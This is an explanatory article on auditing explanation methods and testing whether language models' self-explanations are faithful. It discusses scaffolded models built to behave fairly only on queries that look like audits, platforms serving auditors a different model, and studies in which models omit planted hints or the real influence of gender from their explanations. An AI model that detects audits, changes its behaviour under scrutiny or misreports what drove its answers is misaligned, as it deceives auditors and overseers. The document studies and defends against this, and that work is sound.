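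They propose Counterfactual Training, which trains the model that people will actually use on masked inputs too, so that masked inputs resemble its training data. For every text in a training batch, they add a copy that keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens and has the same label. Ordinary accuracy fell by an average of 0.7 points, as mentioned earlier, and by at most about 1.5 points, on a dataset of medical evidence. On masked texts, accuracy was up to 22.9 points higher than with standard training, and the choice of deletion method made almost no difference.

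The explanations' scores often got worse with Counterfactual Training. Hase and colleagues used random search to find the words whose removal most lowered the model's confidence. On BoolQ, comprehensiveness was 0.56 for ordinary models and 0.32 for those with Counterfactual Training. They think strange inputs make it easier to find words whose removal sends the confidence to an extreme. If so, the ordinary models scored high partly because the test inputs were strange. The experiment does not separate the effect of the seed from other causes, and Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their training may not eliminate that effect.

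Counterfactual Training helps only if the newly trained model is the one deployed, because explanations of that model reveal little about an ordinary model already in use. The training also changes what the test measures. A model trained to predict the label from random fragments learns how probable each label is given the visible words, much like the separate evaluator in EVAL-X. If "great" and "superb" usually occur together, removing one may hardly change the model's confidence. The scores are therefore closer to conditional Shapley values, which also tend to share credit among correlated features.

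### Checking that the changes are realistic

None of these methods guarantees that only the intended feature changed, and all of them except using real neighbours can produce unrealistic inputs. The changed inputs therefore need to be checked.

One check is to train a classifier to distinguish changed inputs from real ones, a method also used to build scaffolded models. With equal numbers of each, accuracy near 50% on new examples means the classifier could not tell them apart. Rong and colleagues trained a small network to mark the filled pixels in each image. It made almost no errors when the filling was a fixed colour, and many more when the filling was a noisy average. A weak classifier can miss differences that the model under study would detect, so it makes sense to try several, including one built from the model's internal activations.

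Qiu and colleagues instead give each changed image an inlier score, which estimates how well it fits the training data. They compare the image's activations near the end of the network with the pattern for each label, and take the highest similarity, h. The score is

s = (h − h_grey) / (h_original − h_grey)

where h_original is the value for the untouched image and h_grey the value for an entirely grey one. They cap the score at 0 and 1. If the three similarities are 0.5 for the changed image, 0.8 for the original and 0.2 for the grey one, then s = 0.5. A confidence of 0.9 on the changed image then counts as only 0.45 when the method computes the explanation. This avoids having to choose a cut-off between realistic and unrealistic images. But similarity to the known labels also falls when a realistic change removes the object. A photograph of an empty beach would get a low score for lacking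 a kite, although there is nothing strange about it.

People can catch problems that automatic scores miss, such as a nine-year-old listed as retired. A sensible test is to mix changed and real inputs, hide which are which, and ask readers to pick out the changed ones, label every input, and note anything that seems wrong. The questions have to be about the inputs. Cohen and colleagues instead asked 22 participants which explanation best fitted the image and the label, which measures how plausible the explanations are. People are also likely to overlook faint noise that a classifier can detect.

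A realistic input can still mislead if the edit changed more than it should have. An editor that replaces "great" with "awful" in a review may also make the review shorter or angrier. The tester should compare the two versions word by word, because an editor that writes out the whole text can alter unmasked words. The tester can also run a control edit, masking the same words but asking the editor to keep the original label. If the model's answer still changes, the editing itself probably affects it.

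For images, Cohen and colleagues check whether the repainted region caused the new answer. After the classifier changes its answer from "husky" to "wolf", they find the areas that now support "wolf" most strongly, and calculate the share of these areas that lie in the repainted region or already supported "wolf" before the repainting. If the share is 80%, the success counts as 0.8 instead of 1. This check has a weakness because it relies on the same explanation method that is being tested to find those areas.

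### When two features never vary separately

If two features always have the same value, no realistic input can show which of them the model uses. A good generative model makes this problem worse. Suppose the model being tested depends completely on the first feature. If we hide that feature and leave the second visible, the generative model restores the first exactly. The output never changes, so the test wrongly suggests that the model being tested doesn't use the first feature.

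Hooker and colleagues recommend removing features in stages and looking for a sudden fall in accuracy. If two identical features determine the label, a retrained model is still always right when one is removed, but can only guess when both are. The fall shows that the pair matters. A tester can also show this without retraining, by changing both features together. The claim should then be about the pair, for example "The decision depends on age and retirement together."

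If the claim has to be about one feature, the best solution is to find or collect real cases in which the two features differ, such as people who retired early. If no such cases are available, the tester has to change one feature alone and should report that no such input occurs in the data. Repeating the test on models trained with other random seeds also helps. If half of the models use the first feature and half use the second, the data did not determine which feature a model uses.

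## Running both tests and reading their disagreement

Realistic changes show how a model responds to inputs like those it receives in use, while unrealistic changes show how it responds to inputs for which its training does little to determine the output. Many LIME and SHAP queries use inputs of this second kind. Either result can mislead on its own, so a careful tester makes the same change in both realistic and unrealistic settings and compares the effects.

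### The procedure

1. Write the explanation as a prediction that names the feature, the change, the kind of input and the smallest effect that would count. "Flipping an applicant's recorded gender will change fewer than 5% of decisions" is specific enough.
2. Draw a sample of real inputs and change the feature in each as realistically as possible. Record anything else that changes with it.
3. Make a distorted copy of each input, for example by adding random noise to the other columns, and change the feature there too. Both versions of a copy must contain the same noise, so that they differ only in the feature.
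4. Add control changes in both sets. Change a feature that the explanation calls unimportant, change one that certainly matters, and run some inputs twice without changing anything.
5. Before running the model, fix the measure, the sample size and the rule for deciding whether there is an effect.
6. Run all the queries in random order.
7. In each set, subtract the effect of the unimportant feature from the effect of the feature under test. Then compare the two sets.

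### An invented lending example

The numbers in this example are invented. A lender says its model ignores gender. Its SHAP chart shows income with most of the importance, and gender and preferred contact method (phone or email) with the same importance, close to zero. If the chart is right about how the model treats real applicants, flipping gender should matter as little as switching from phone to email. An auditor takes 400 real applications, makes one noisy copy of each, and counts how many decisions change.

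| Change | 400 real applications | 400 noisy copies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gender flipped | 120 (30%) | 2 (0.5%) |
| Contact method switched | 4 (1%) | 3 (0.75%) |
| Income halved | 90 (22.5%) | 140 (35%) |
| Nothing changed, run twice | 0 | 0 |

The 95% margin of error on the 30% is 1.96·√(0.3·0.7/400) = 0.045, or 4.5 percentage points. This formula is unreliable for very small counts, so the range for 2 changes in 400, about 0.1% to 1.8%, comes from an exact calculation. The prediction of fewer than 5% therefore holds on the noisy copies and fails on the real applications. The income row rules out the possibility that the noise made every copy so weak an application that no change could get it approved.

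Counting changed decisions doesn't show who benefits. If the model approved the version recorded as a man and refused the version recorded as a woman in 114 of the 120 pairs, it would favour men. With a 60–60 split, its decisions would still depend on gender, but neither group would come out ahead overall.

### What happens without controls

Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested whether a patient's race and sex affect how six language models answer medical exam questions. They took 150 questions and put a short description before each, such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with". Six descriptions combined two sexes with three ethnic groups. Across 5,400 comparisons with the original questions, 1,097 answers changed, or 20.3%. (The separate rates they report for the six models average 36%, so even the total is uncertain.)

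It is hard to tell how many of these changes had anything to do with race or sex. When a question did not open with a patient's age in the expected form, the program inserted an age of 45. As a result, one question described a 45-year-old white male who presents with a 25-year-old woman. The models also ran at a temperature of 0.7, which makes answers partly random, so some answers would have changed even with no description added.

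A neutral opening such as "A patient presents with" would have measured the effect of the clumsy sentence, and repeated runs of the original question the randomness. Comparing the descriptions with each other would also help, because "white male" and "white female" share the same template and invented age. Purkayastha and colleagues call the experiment a stress test, not a clean causal intervention.

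### Choosing the measure and the sample size

A yes-or-no decision can hide an effect. If an applicant scores far above the lender's cut-off, changing the applicant's stated gender may lower the score without changing the approval. Rawal and colleagues point out that LIME and SHAP assume a model's output varies continuously and usually moves when a few features change, which is a poor assumption for a language model that answers only yes or no. Where the model gives a score, the tester should record it as well as the decision.

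A test can also miss an effect if the model gives almost every input the same answer. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models to screen job applicants and, in one version, told them to accept only the top 10%. Claude 4 Sonnet then rejected nearly everyone, so Karvonen and Marks used an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for that version. A model that rejects every candidate shows no effect of race, even though race might affect its decisions under a less demanding instruction.

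To estimate a rate p within a margin m, the tester needs about

n = 1.96²·p·(1 − p)/m²

pairs. With p = 0.3 and m = 0.045, this gives 398. A tester who has no idea what p will be should use 0.5, which gives the largest sample, here 474. These margins assume a random sample of the inputs that the claim is about.

A claim of no effect also needs a sample size, because even if none of n pairs changes, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which is 0.75% for 400 pairs. When the range of plausible values includes both zero and the smallest effect that would matter, the tester should report the test as inconclusive.

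Carmichael and Scheirer detected scaffolds by comparing real and perturbed COMPAS records, and the score became stable at about 1,000 perturbed records. Their method also lost little accuracy when it learned what normal answers look like from only 10% of the data. An auditor who pays for each query may therefore be able to afford such a check.

The two tests disagree only if their effects differ by more than chance would explain. If the effect is 6 points on realistic inputs and 4 on unrealistic ones, only the first passes a 5-point cut-off, but the difference between them may be due to chance. The tester should calculate that difference and its margin of error. In the lending example, the difference is 29.5 points, plus or minus about 4.5.

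### The four possible results

| Effect on realistic inputs | Effect on unrealistic inputs | What this suggests | Follow-up test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | The claim holds within the range tested | Make the change in another way, and test groups that the sample missed |
| Yes | No | The model switches its behaviour, or correlated features changed as well | Change the feature alone, then the correlated features alone, then add noise in small steps |
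| No | Yes | The explanation describes behaviour never met in use, or the realistic changes were too small | Widen the realistic changes to the full range found in real data |
| No | No | The feature is irrelevant or redundant | Change it together with the features that could replace it |

When both tests show an effect, the result covers only the inputs and changes tested. For example, a test on applicants aged 25 to 60 gives little evidence about an applicant aged 80. The two effects can also differ in size, and the one from the realistic change is the better predictor of the model's decisions in use.

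**Effect only on realistic inputs.** In the lending example, the auditor changed only gender, so correlated features cannot explain the result. They could explain it if the auditor had instead compared similar male and female applicants, who may also differ in occupation or working hours.

To look for a switch, the auditor can add noise to the other columns in small steps and flip gender at each step. In an ordinary model, the effect of gender will probably fade gradually. In a scaffolded model, it should drop sharply when the detector begins to recognise the noise. A sharp drop suggests a switch but doesn't prove there is one, since some ordinary models, such as decision trees, also change their answers abruptly.

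A follow-up analysis can trace an effect to one feature. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that five language models favoured women when scoring candidates for Japanese companies, even when instructed to disregard name and gender. An analysis of how much the scores relied on the name, together with a privacy filter, indicated that the models mostly inferred gender from the name. Removing names may not be enough, and the paper advises auditing that step too before using it.

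**Effect only on unrealistic inputs.** *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) points out that this pattern can arise without any deception, when a model matches the true relationship on all real data but departs from it elsewhere.

But the realistic changes may have been too small. If a tester raises incomes by 2% in real applications while the noise changes them by 50%, only the noisy set will show an effect. An experiment by Rawal and colleagues shows how hard it can be to tell these cases apart. They altered a diabetes dataset so that age had no correlation with the diagnosis, and trained a model on it. SHAP and LIME still gave age some importance, while their own method, which uses only real records, gave it almost none.

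Rawal and colleagues count this against SHAP and LIME, and they are right to for someone studying diabetes. But it doesn't show that the model ignores age. The model could use age in combination with another feature, or because of chance patterns in the training data. Changing the ages in real patients' records, within the range found among otherwise similar patients, would show directly whether the model uses age.

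When neither test shows an effect, the model may still use the feature. For example, a model may approve anyone who has either a salary record or a large bank balance. If an applicant has both, removing one changes nothing, but removing both changes the decision. Testing groups of features finds such cases, but the number of possible groups grows quickly with the number of features, so the tester has to pick features that are likely to substitute for each other.

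The census network that Frye and colleagues trained to stop depending on the sex column would probably fall in this row if a tester flipped only that column. If the realistic set also changed marital status, occupation and other columns as they tend to vary between men and women, the network could instead fall in the row for an effect only on realistic inputs. Testers therefore need a record of which columns they changed to interpret the result.

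### Why a scaffolded model fails the paired test

Suppose the lender's model is a scaffold, which applies a biased rule f to applications that look real and a harmless rule to the rest. Let x be a real application and x′ the same application with gender flipped. If the detector classifies both as real, the model returns f(x) and f(x′), which differ wherever the biased rule depends on gender. The lender can remove this difference only by giving x and x′ the same answer. The model would then no longer discriminate by recorded gender on realistic applications, which is what the auditor wanted.

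The lender might try to have the detector recognise the flipped versions. If they look just like real applications, the detector will flag the same share of both, so the more flipped applications it catches, the more real applicants the lender has to stop discriminating against. If the flipped versions look odd, for example because a man's record now lists maternity leave, the detector can single them out. Even this may not hide the effect, because the model would give the biased answer on x and the harmless one on x′, and those answers will often differ. An equally odd change to an irrelevant feature would also change many decisions, and the auditor would see that the model reacts to oddness.

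Flipping only the gender column will not find discrimination that occurs through other columns, such as occupation, so the auditor still has to compare decisions for real men and women.

### Published comparisons

Carmichael and Scheirer's detection method is close to a paired test, because it compares a model's outputs on real records with its outputs on the queries LIME and SHAP generate. It does not change one chosen feature, though, so it can show that a model behaves differently on the two kinds of record but not what the model hides.

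*Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling* (Saito, Capel and colleagues, 2020) compared the same explanation method on unrealistic and realistic queries. It replaced LIME's random noise with realistic records from a generative adversarial network, a system that learns to produce data resembling its training examples. On three real datasets, this version detected models with hidden biases more accurately than standard LIME.

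Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021) ran a harder test in *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception*, whose title refers to cars that reduced their emissions only when they detected an official test. They improved LIME and SHAP with three data generators, and let the attacker train the detector on data from the same generators. They also varied how certain the detector had to be before the model switched to its harmless rule.

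Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja give the example of a dataset containing the size and price of houses. When SHAP explains a model's output for a large house, some of its queries pair the large size with a very low price, which is easy to recognise as artificial. A generator that has learned the link between size and price mostly produces expensive large houses. They report that using such realistic samples made both SHAP and LIME harder to fool. IME, a related method that swaps in values from existing records, was the most robust of the three. Earlier work had not tested it against this attack.

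An auditor could run the standard and improved versions of LIME on the same model and compare the explanations. If race appears important only in the improved version's explanation, the model deserves a closer look. However, all the deceptive models in these experiments followed the design of Slack and colleagues, so the results are weaker evidence about other methods of deception.

Karvonen and Marks found that realistic details changed the behaviour of models that nobody had built to deceive. They changed the names on job applications to signal race or gender, and always told the models not to discriminate. With short prompts like those in earlier studies, four open models showed racial gaps in interview rates of no more than about 2 percentage points. When the researchers added a company's name, location and a description of its culture, the gap for one of these models, Mistral Small 24B,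 rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. Three commercial models developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when the prompt described Meta and asked for a plain yes or no.

Only the names differed within each pair, so correlated features don't explain the result, and there is no reason to suspect a scaffold. More likely, the effect of the name depends on the rest of the prompt. To test whether the diversity language in Meta's description was responsible, Karvonen and Marks deleted every phrase about diversity, and the gap stayed about the same size. They acknowledge that their realistic prompts usually lacked the detailed job description that real screening would include. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact gaps may not apply to current ones.

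None of these studies makes the same single-feature change in both settings and also includes control changes, so they support only parts of the procedure.

### Models that recognise the audit

The paired test assumes that the auditor's realistic queries are indistinguishable from ordinary use. A lender might recognise the auditor's account, notice two nearly identical applications arriving within minutes, or check whether the applicant exists. The auditor can make detection harder by sending only one version of each application, chosen at random, and comparing approval rates between the versions. This makes the estimate less precise. With 200 applications in each group and an approval rate near 50%, the margin of error on the difference is about 10 percentage points.

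A company can also give the auditor a different model from the one it deploys. In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023) consider platforms that give auditors a special interface for their queries. They prove that an auditor with no other source cannot detect any manipulation that satisfies the fairness threshold. Realistic inputs don't help, because the answers come from the wrong model.

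Their solution is to compare the interface's answers with those that ordinary users receive. The two sources rarely match perfectly. A hiring platform's audit interface may have a field for gender while the public one accepts only a résumé, so the auditor has to guess gender from first names. If the matching is right with probability p and the platform changes a share γ of the answers, the expected rate of mismatches is

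γ·p + (1 − γ)·(1 − p)

The rule for French names is 94.2% accurate (p = 0.942), so an honest platform produces mismatches in 5.8% of cases. With γ = 0.32, the rate is 34.1%. In 127 comparisons, that is about 7 mismatches in the first case and 43 in the second.

They simulated this with census data and a model that predicted high incomes for women at 0.24 times the rate for men. The platform could raise this ratio to the required 0.8 by changing 32% of the negative answers for women. The paper reports that 127 cross-checks out of 750 queries caught these changes 70% of the time. Its formula gives almost 100% for the same numbers, perhaps because the simulated platform changed only answers about women, not 32% of all answers.

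Garcia Bourrée and colleagues give separate verdicts for "unfair" and "manipulative", since a platform can be one without the other and the law may treat them differently. They also insist that the auditor estimate p from independent data. A platform that could influence the estimate would claim that the matching is unreliable, and the auditor would then mistake manipulation for ordinary errors. Their method still fails if the platform recognises the auditor on the public interface.

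Some auditors cannot run a paired test. According to Rawal and colleagues, Article 74(12) of the European Union's AI Act lets regulators see a system's outputs on fixed data but not on inputs of their own. Regulators would have to look for suitable pairs among the existing records.

### Rare inputs, interactions and many claims

If the lender discriminates only against a group that makes up 0.1% of applicants, a sample of 400 has a 67% chance of including none of them. Auditors who suspect discrimination against such a small group have to sample it separately.

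An average can also hide an effect that depends on another feature. Suppose gender matters only for part-time workers, who make up 10% of the 400 applications, and flipping it changes the decision for half of them. The overall rate is then 5%, although the rate among part-time workers is 50%. The auditor can report results for such groups separately, but with only 40 applications the margin of error is about 15 percentage points.

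Language models have many more combinations to check. The racial gap disappeared when Karvonen and Marks asked the commercial models to reason before answering, but it returned when they added the instruction to accept only the top 10%. A tester who stopped after the first change would have concluded that the problem was solved.

Testing more features raises the chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. One correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, which gives 0.25% for each. This raises the multiplier in the margin from 1.96 to about 3.02, so keeping the same margin takes about 2.4 times as many pairs, or roughly 950 instead of 400. The auditor can need fewer pairs by naming a few main claims in advance and treating any other effects as tentative until they are tested on new data.

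## Testing the explanations language models give of their own answers

A lender that screens loan applications with a language model can ask the model why it rejected one, and it may answer that the applicant's income was too low. An auditor can test this self-explanation much as they would test a SHAP chart, by changing the income and running the model again. But unlike the chart, the answer doesn't give each feature a number, so the auditor first has to decide what it implies about the features it mentions and the ones it leaves out.

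*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes whether a model's explanation describes how it reached its answer from whether the answer depends on the text of the explanation. The answer can depend on that text only if the model writes its reasoning before it answers. Tests that change the input mostly address the first question, so they also work for explanations that come after the answer.

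### Adding a word

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, introduced a simple test:

1. Run the model on a text and record its answer.
2. Insert a word or a short phrase, run the model again and read its new explanation.
3. If the answer has changed and the new explanation does not mention the insertion, count the explanation as unfaithful.

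In one example, a model had to decide whether a description of a man in a black suit supports the sentence "A tall person in a suit", contradicts it, or does neither. It answered "neither". When the sentence became "A tall person in a blue suit", it answered "contradicts", but its explanation was that a man is not a tall person.

Atanasova and colleagues tested four kinds of small language model on three datasets. For the kind that did worst on each dataset, they found at least one such insertion for 37% of sentence pairs, 52% of common-sense problems and 59% of multiple-choice questions. They warn against reading these figures as overall rates of unfaithfulness. They tried 16 random insertions and 16 from a trained editor on each text, and counted the text as a failure if the model failed on any one of them. A longer search would have found more failures.

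They also ran a test similar to sufficiency, in which they turned the reasons in an explanation into a new input and checked whether the model still gave the same answer. In the common-sense task, where the model picks the sentence that makes no sense, they replaced the sensible sentence with the explanation. The answer changed in 23% to 40% of cases. Some of these changes may have come from the unfamiliar wording, since an explanation does not read like the sentence it replaces.

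### Small effects and needless mentions

Siegel and colleagues found two faults in the insertion test. First, it only checks whether the top answer changes, so a word that raises an answer's probability from 49% to 51% can count as important, while one that raises it from 1% to 49% does not. Second, a model can pass by repeating the whole input as its explanation, because the explanation then mentions every inserted word.

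To fix the first fault, they measure how far an insertion shifts all the answer probabilities:

shift = ½ · (the sum over all answers of |probability after − probability before|)

With two possible answers, the shifts in the two cases above are 0.02 and 0.48. Calculating the correlation between the size of the shift and whether the explanation mentions the word fixes the second problem. Repeating the input no longer improves the score, because the explanation then mentions unimportant words as often as important ones.

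The two scores can disagree sharply. The table shows the results for Llama 2 70B when it answered first and explained afterwards.

| Dataset | Explanation omitted a word that changed the answer | Correlation between shift and mention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentence pairs | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| Common-sense problems | 70.0% | 0.172 |

The multiple-choice explanations look best in the first column and worst in the second. They tended to repeat large parts of the question, so they mentioned most inserted words whether or not the words mattered. This is a problem for using the original test to measure progress, because a better score could partly reflect longer explanations. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025), for example, uses the test to score a method for improving explanations.

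The correlation has its own weakness, described by Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*: it depends on what share of the insertions change the model's answer. Suppose a model's explanations mention 90% of the inserted words that changed its answer and 50% of those that did not. If half of all insertions change the answer, the correlation between change and mention is 0.44. If only 1.4% do, as for one large model on the common-sense problems, the correlation is 0.09, even though the mention rates are the same. They therefore propose a score based only on the two mention rates. It would be 0.70 in both cases, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

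The paper covers 75 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and larger models generally scored higher on every measure. The inputs were a weak point, because random adjectives and adverbs usually produce very unnatural sentences. The researchers had another model rate the sentences for naturalness and kept only the top 5%, because even the top 20% included many odd ones.

A realistic insertion can still be hard to interpret. One text described an older man sweeping the ground while someone entered a building, and the model had to judge whether the man was outdoors. Changing "building" to "greyish building" raised its probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 93.8%. Its explanation was that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, with no mention of "greyish". The test counts this explanation as unfaithful, which is right if an explanation should identify what changed the answer. But the added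 word may have led the model to rely on the sweeping, a possibility that Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge for their own insertions.

### Changing a whole concept

People usually want to know whether a model used a concept, such as a candidate's gender, rather than whether it is sensitive to a single word, such as "greyish". *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) therefore changes whole concepts, using a second language model to write the new versions.

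In one test, GPT-3.5 had to choose between two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the genders were swapped and nothing else changed, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personal traits, but never gender.

Matton and colleagues calculate two numbers for each concept. The first is its effect on the answers, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the answers do not change. For the gender swap it is

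0.70·ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30·ln(0.30/0.74) ≈ 0.42

The second number is how often the explanations imply that the concept mattered, which is 0 here. The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation between the two numbers across all its concepts. A question may contain only a few concepts, which makes a single correlation unreliable, so the method uses a statistical model to combine evidence from similar questions.

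This method's main advantage is that it shows developers what the explanations leave out, which is more useful than a single low faithfulness score. On questions about social bias, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave explanations that hid the influence of safety measures, a pattern that earlier studies of the same dataset had not reported. On medical questions, some explanations misstated which evidence had affected the answer.

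However, the method assumes that each concept can change while the others stay fixed. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) applied it to a table of cancer patients and got a record of a woman in her thirties who had reached menopause at 40 or later. In an employment table, it produced a record of an executive with a very low salary. Shuffling a column creates the same kind of impossible record.

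### Letting the model write the change

A tester can also ask the model itself which change would flip its answer. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, had ten models classify a text, edit it as little as possible so that the answer would flip, and then classify the edited version. With each doubling in model size, the edits succeeded more often, by about 12 percentage points.

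A model's ability to flip its own answer by editing the input is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it seems. A model that can turn a positive film review into a clearly negative one will usually flip its answer, even if it has no idea which words it relied on the first time. Kalyvas and colleagues' result on prompting is more informative. When they asked the models to name the key evidence before editing, the edits were smaller and overlapped more with words that people had marked as important, which made the explanations more plausible. But the edits also flipped the answer less often, so the explanations were less faithful.

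### Planted hints

In a planted-hint test, the tester adds a cue that points to one answer, such as a remark that the user thinks it is B. If the model switches to B, the cue probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention the cue. Repeated runs without the cue show how often the model switches by chance.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that such cues could distort a model's step-by-step reasoning without being mentioned in it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, reported similar omissions in reasoning models, which write out a long train of thought before answering.

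*Lie to Me* (2026) extended the test to more model families and compared the reasoning with the final answer. GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the hint in 93.0% of its reasoning texts but in none of its answers. The figures were 97.8% and 5.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and 97.8% and 3.0% for Step-3.5-Flash. Someone who reads only these models' answers would therefore almost never learn about the hint.

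Deciding what counts as an acknowledgement is hard. In *Lie to Me*, Claude Sonnet classified 69.7% of the explanations as faithful, while a combination of keyword matching and another model classified 82.6% as faithful. For hints that appeal to the user's opinion, the gap was 43 percentage points. *Lie to Me* also reports that models acknowledge social pressure less often than hints that involve breaking rules, but this result may depend partly on the choice of judge.

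Planted hints are useful because the tester knows what was added and can choose an influence that a model might have reason to conceal. They reveal much less about explanations for ordinary inputs. Real loan applications don't contain remarks about the right answer, and a model that doesn't mention such remarks may still report accurately how it used income. Conversely, training could teach a model to mention every suspicious hint while its explanations still leave out the influence of gender.

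The test also works only when hints change answers. If a hint sways a model on 20 questions out of 1,000, the result rests on 20 explanations, and if half of them mention the hint, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues argue that this problem grows as models get better at resisting hints. They quote the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a description of the model and its safety tests, in which Anthropic said it did not have "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". In 2026 they still described developers' means of testing explanations as limited, but they cited the same 2025 card, so their remark is not evidence about later cards.

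### Predicting the model's answers

Mayne and colleagues start from the idea that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do on similar inputs. Their test has four steps:

1. Give a model an input, such as a patient's record, and ask for a yes-or-no answer and an explanation.
2. Pick a second record that differs from the first in at most two features.
3. Show another model, the predictor, both records and the first answer, and have it guess the second answer. Do this once without the explanation and once with it.
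4. Run the original model on the second record to see which guesses were right.

The gain in accuracy is difficult to compare between models, since there is less room to improve when the predictor already does well. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide it by the largest possible gain and call the result Normalized Simulatability Gain, or NSG:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

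If explanations raise accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, NSG is 0.09/0.30 = 0.30, which means the error rate falls by 30%. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative score means the explanations make predictions worse.

The tests used 1,000 pairs of inputs from each of seven datasets, which cover heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, income, bank marketing, staff turnover and moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. Most of the changed inputs are real records, which avoids impossible combinations. The exceptions are the staff turnover data, which the paper lists as synthetic, and the moral dilemmas, which a program generated. The paired dilemmas differ in how many people of each kind are involved.

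The study tested 18 models from five families, and the results are averages over five predictors. Explanations from all 18 models helped the predictors, with NSG ranging from 11.0% for Qwen 3 0.6B to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. The last column of the table shows how often all five predictors guessed wrong despite having the explanation. Mayne and colleagues call such explanations highly misleading.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | Highly misleading |
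| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |

NSG rose steadily with size among the Qwen models but showed no clear trend among the commercial ones. Giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 more time to reason made little or no difference.

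In one case, GPT-5.2 gave a misleading explanation when asked whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the genders were reversed, it chose to swerve. Someone who believed the stated principle would have wrongly predicted that it would choose to continue again.

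The term "highly misleading" is a little too strong for the whole category. An explanation is included whenever all five predictors are wrong after seeing it, even if they would have been wrong without it. Random variation in the model's answers also makes some errors unavoidable. For Qwen 3 32B, a predictor that always knew the most likely answer would reach an NSG of only 77.8%. The measured value was 35.6%, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

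The scores behind these averages also differ widely between subjects. NSG was 42.8% on the diabetes data but only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas, where explanations from every Gemma model made predictions worse. The lowest reported score among these models was −30.4%, for Gemma 3 12B. An auditor checking whether a model is honest about moral or social judgements should therefore not rely on its score for medical records.

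Mayne and colleagues also checked which features had changed when explanations misled the predictors. In the income data, misleading explanations were about as common when race, sex or age had changed as when they had not, but a change in education made them more common. They conclude that the models were mainly having trouble describing how they used relevant features, rather than hiding bias. Individual cases can still look like concealment, as when Claude Sonnet 4.5 left race and marital status out of an explanation even though its prediction changed when those two features did.

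### How much comes from self-knowledge

An explanation might help a predictor without containing anything specific to the model that wrote it. Without explanations, the predictors expected too many changes. When the model's answer stayed the same, they wrongly guessed that it would change in 17% to 39% of cases, depending on the predictor. Explanations cut this error by about a third to a half. Almost any sensible text supporting the first answer might have had some of this effect.

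To check, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family of models, choosing models that had given the same answer. They used only the three best models from each family. The original explanations still worked better, even where the replacement came from a stronger model:

| Family | NSG with own explanations | NSG with other models' explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
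| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The advantage is statistically reliable in every model family. It also appears for Gemma 3, whose models do not write hidden reasoning first, so it cannot come only from rereading that reasoning. But the advantage is small. The replacements achieved 88% to 95% of the original gain, so explanations from another model that agrees provide most of the same benefit.

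The comparison was also a fairly easy test for self-explanations, because the other models were explaining their own answers rather than trying to explain the model under study. An outside model that had seen a few hundred of the studied model's decisions might do better. Mayne and colleagues conclude that self-explanations contain information that cannot be derived from a model's inputs and outputs. But this experiment gave the outside models only one matching answer, so it supports the narrower claim that a model's own explanation adds information beyond what one answer provides.

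### Objections to the prediction test

All the main tasks have two possible answers, and six of the seven use short records with 8 to 13 features. Mayne and colleagues leave longer written answers as an open problem. They also tested questions about social bias, with changes written by a language model, and found an NSG of 9.4% for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B. These scores are much closer to those for the moral dilemmas than to the overall averages.

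The score also depends on the predictor. Calculated from the accuracies in the paper, NSG is about 23% to 24% for the two strongest predictors and 33% to 36% for the other three. This comparison is rough because the two groups judged different numbers of pairs, but it suggests that part of the measured benefit came from helping weak predictors with cases that stronger ones could get right without help.

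A more basic objection is that an explanation can predict a model's answers without describing how the model produces them. In the example of the model with two identical features, the model uses the first feature, but an explanation that names the second still predicts the model's answer correctly in every real case. Such an explanation would mislead an engineer trying to repair the model.

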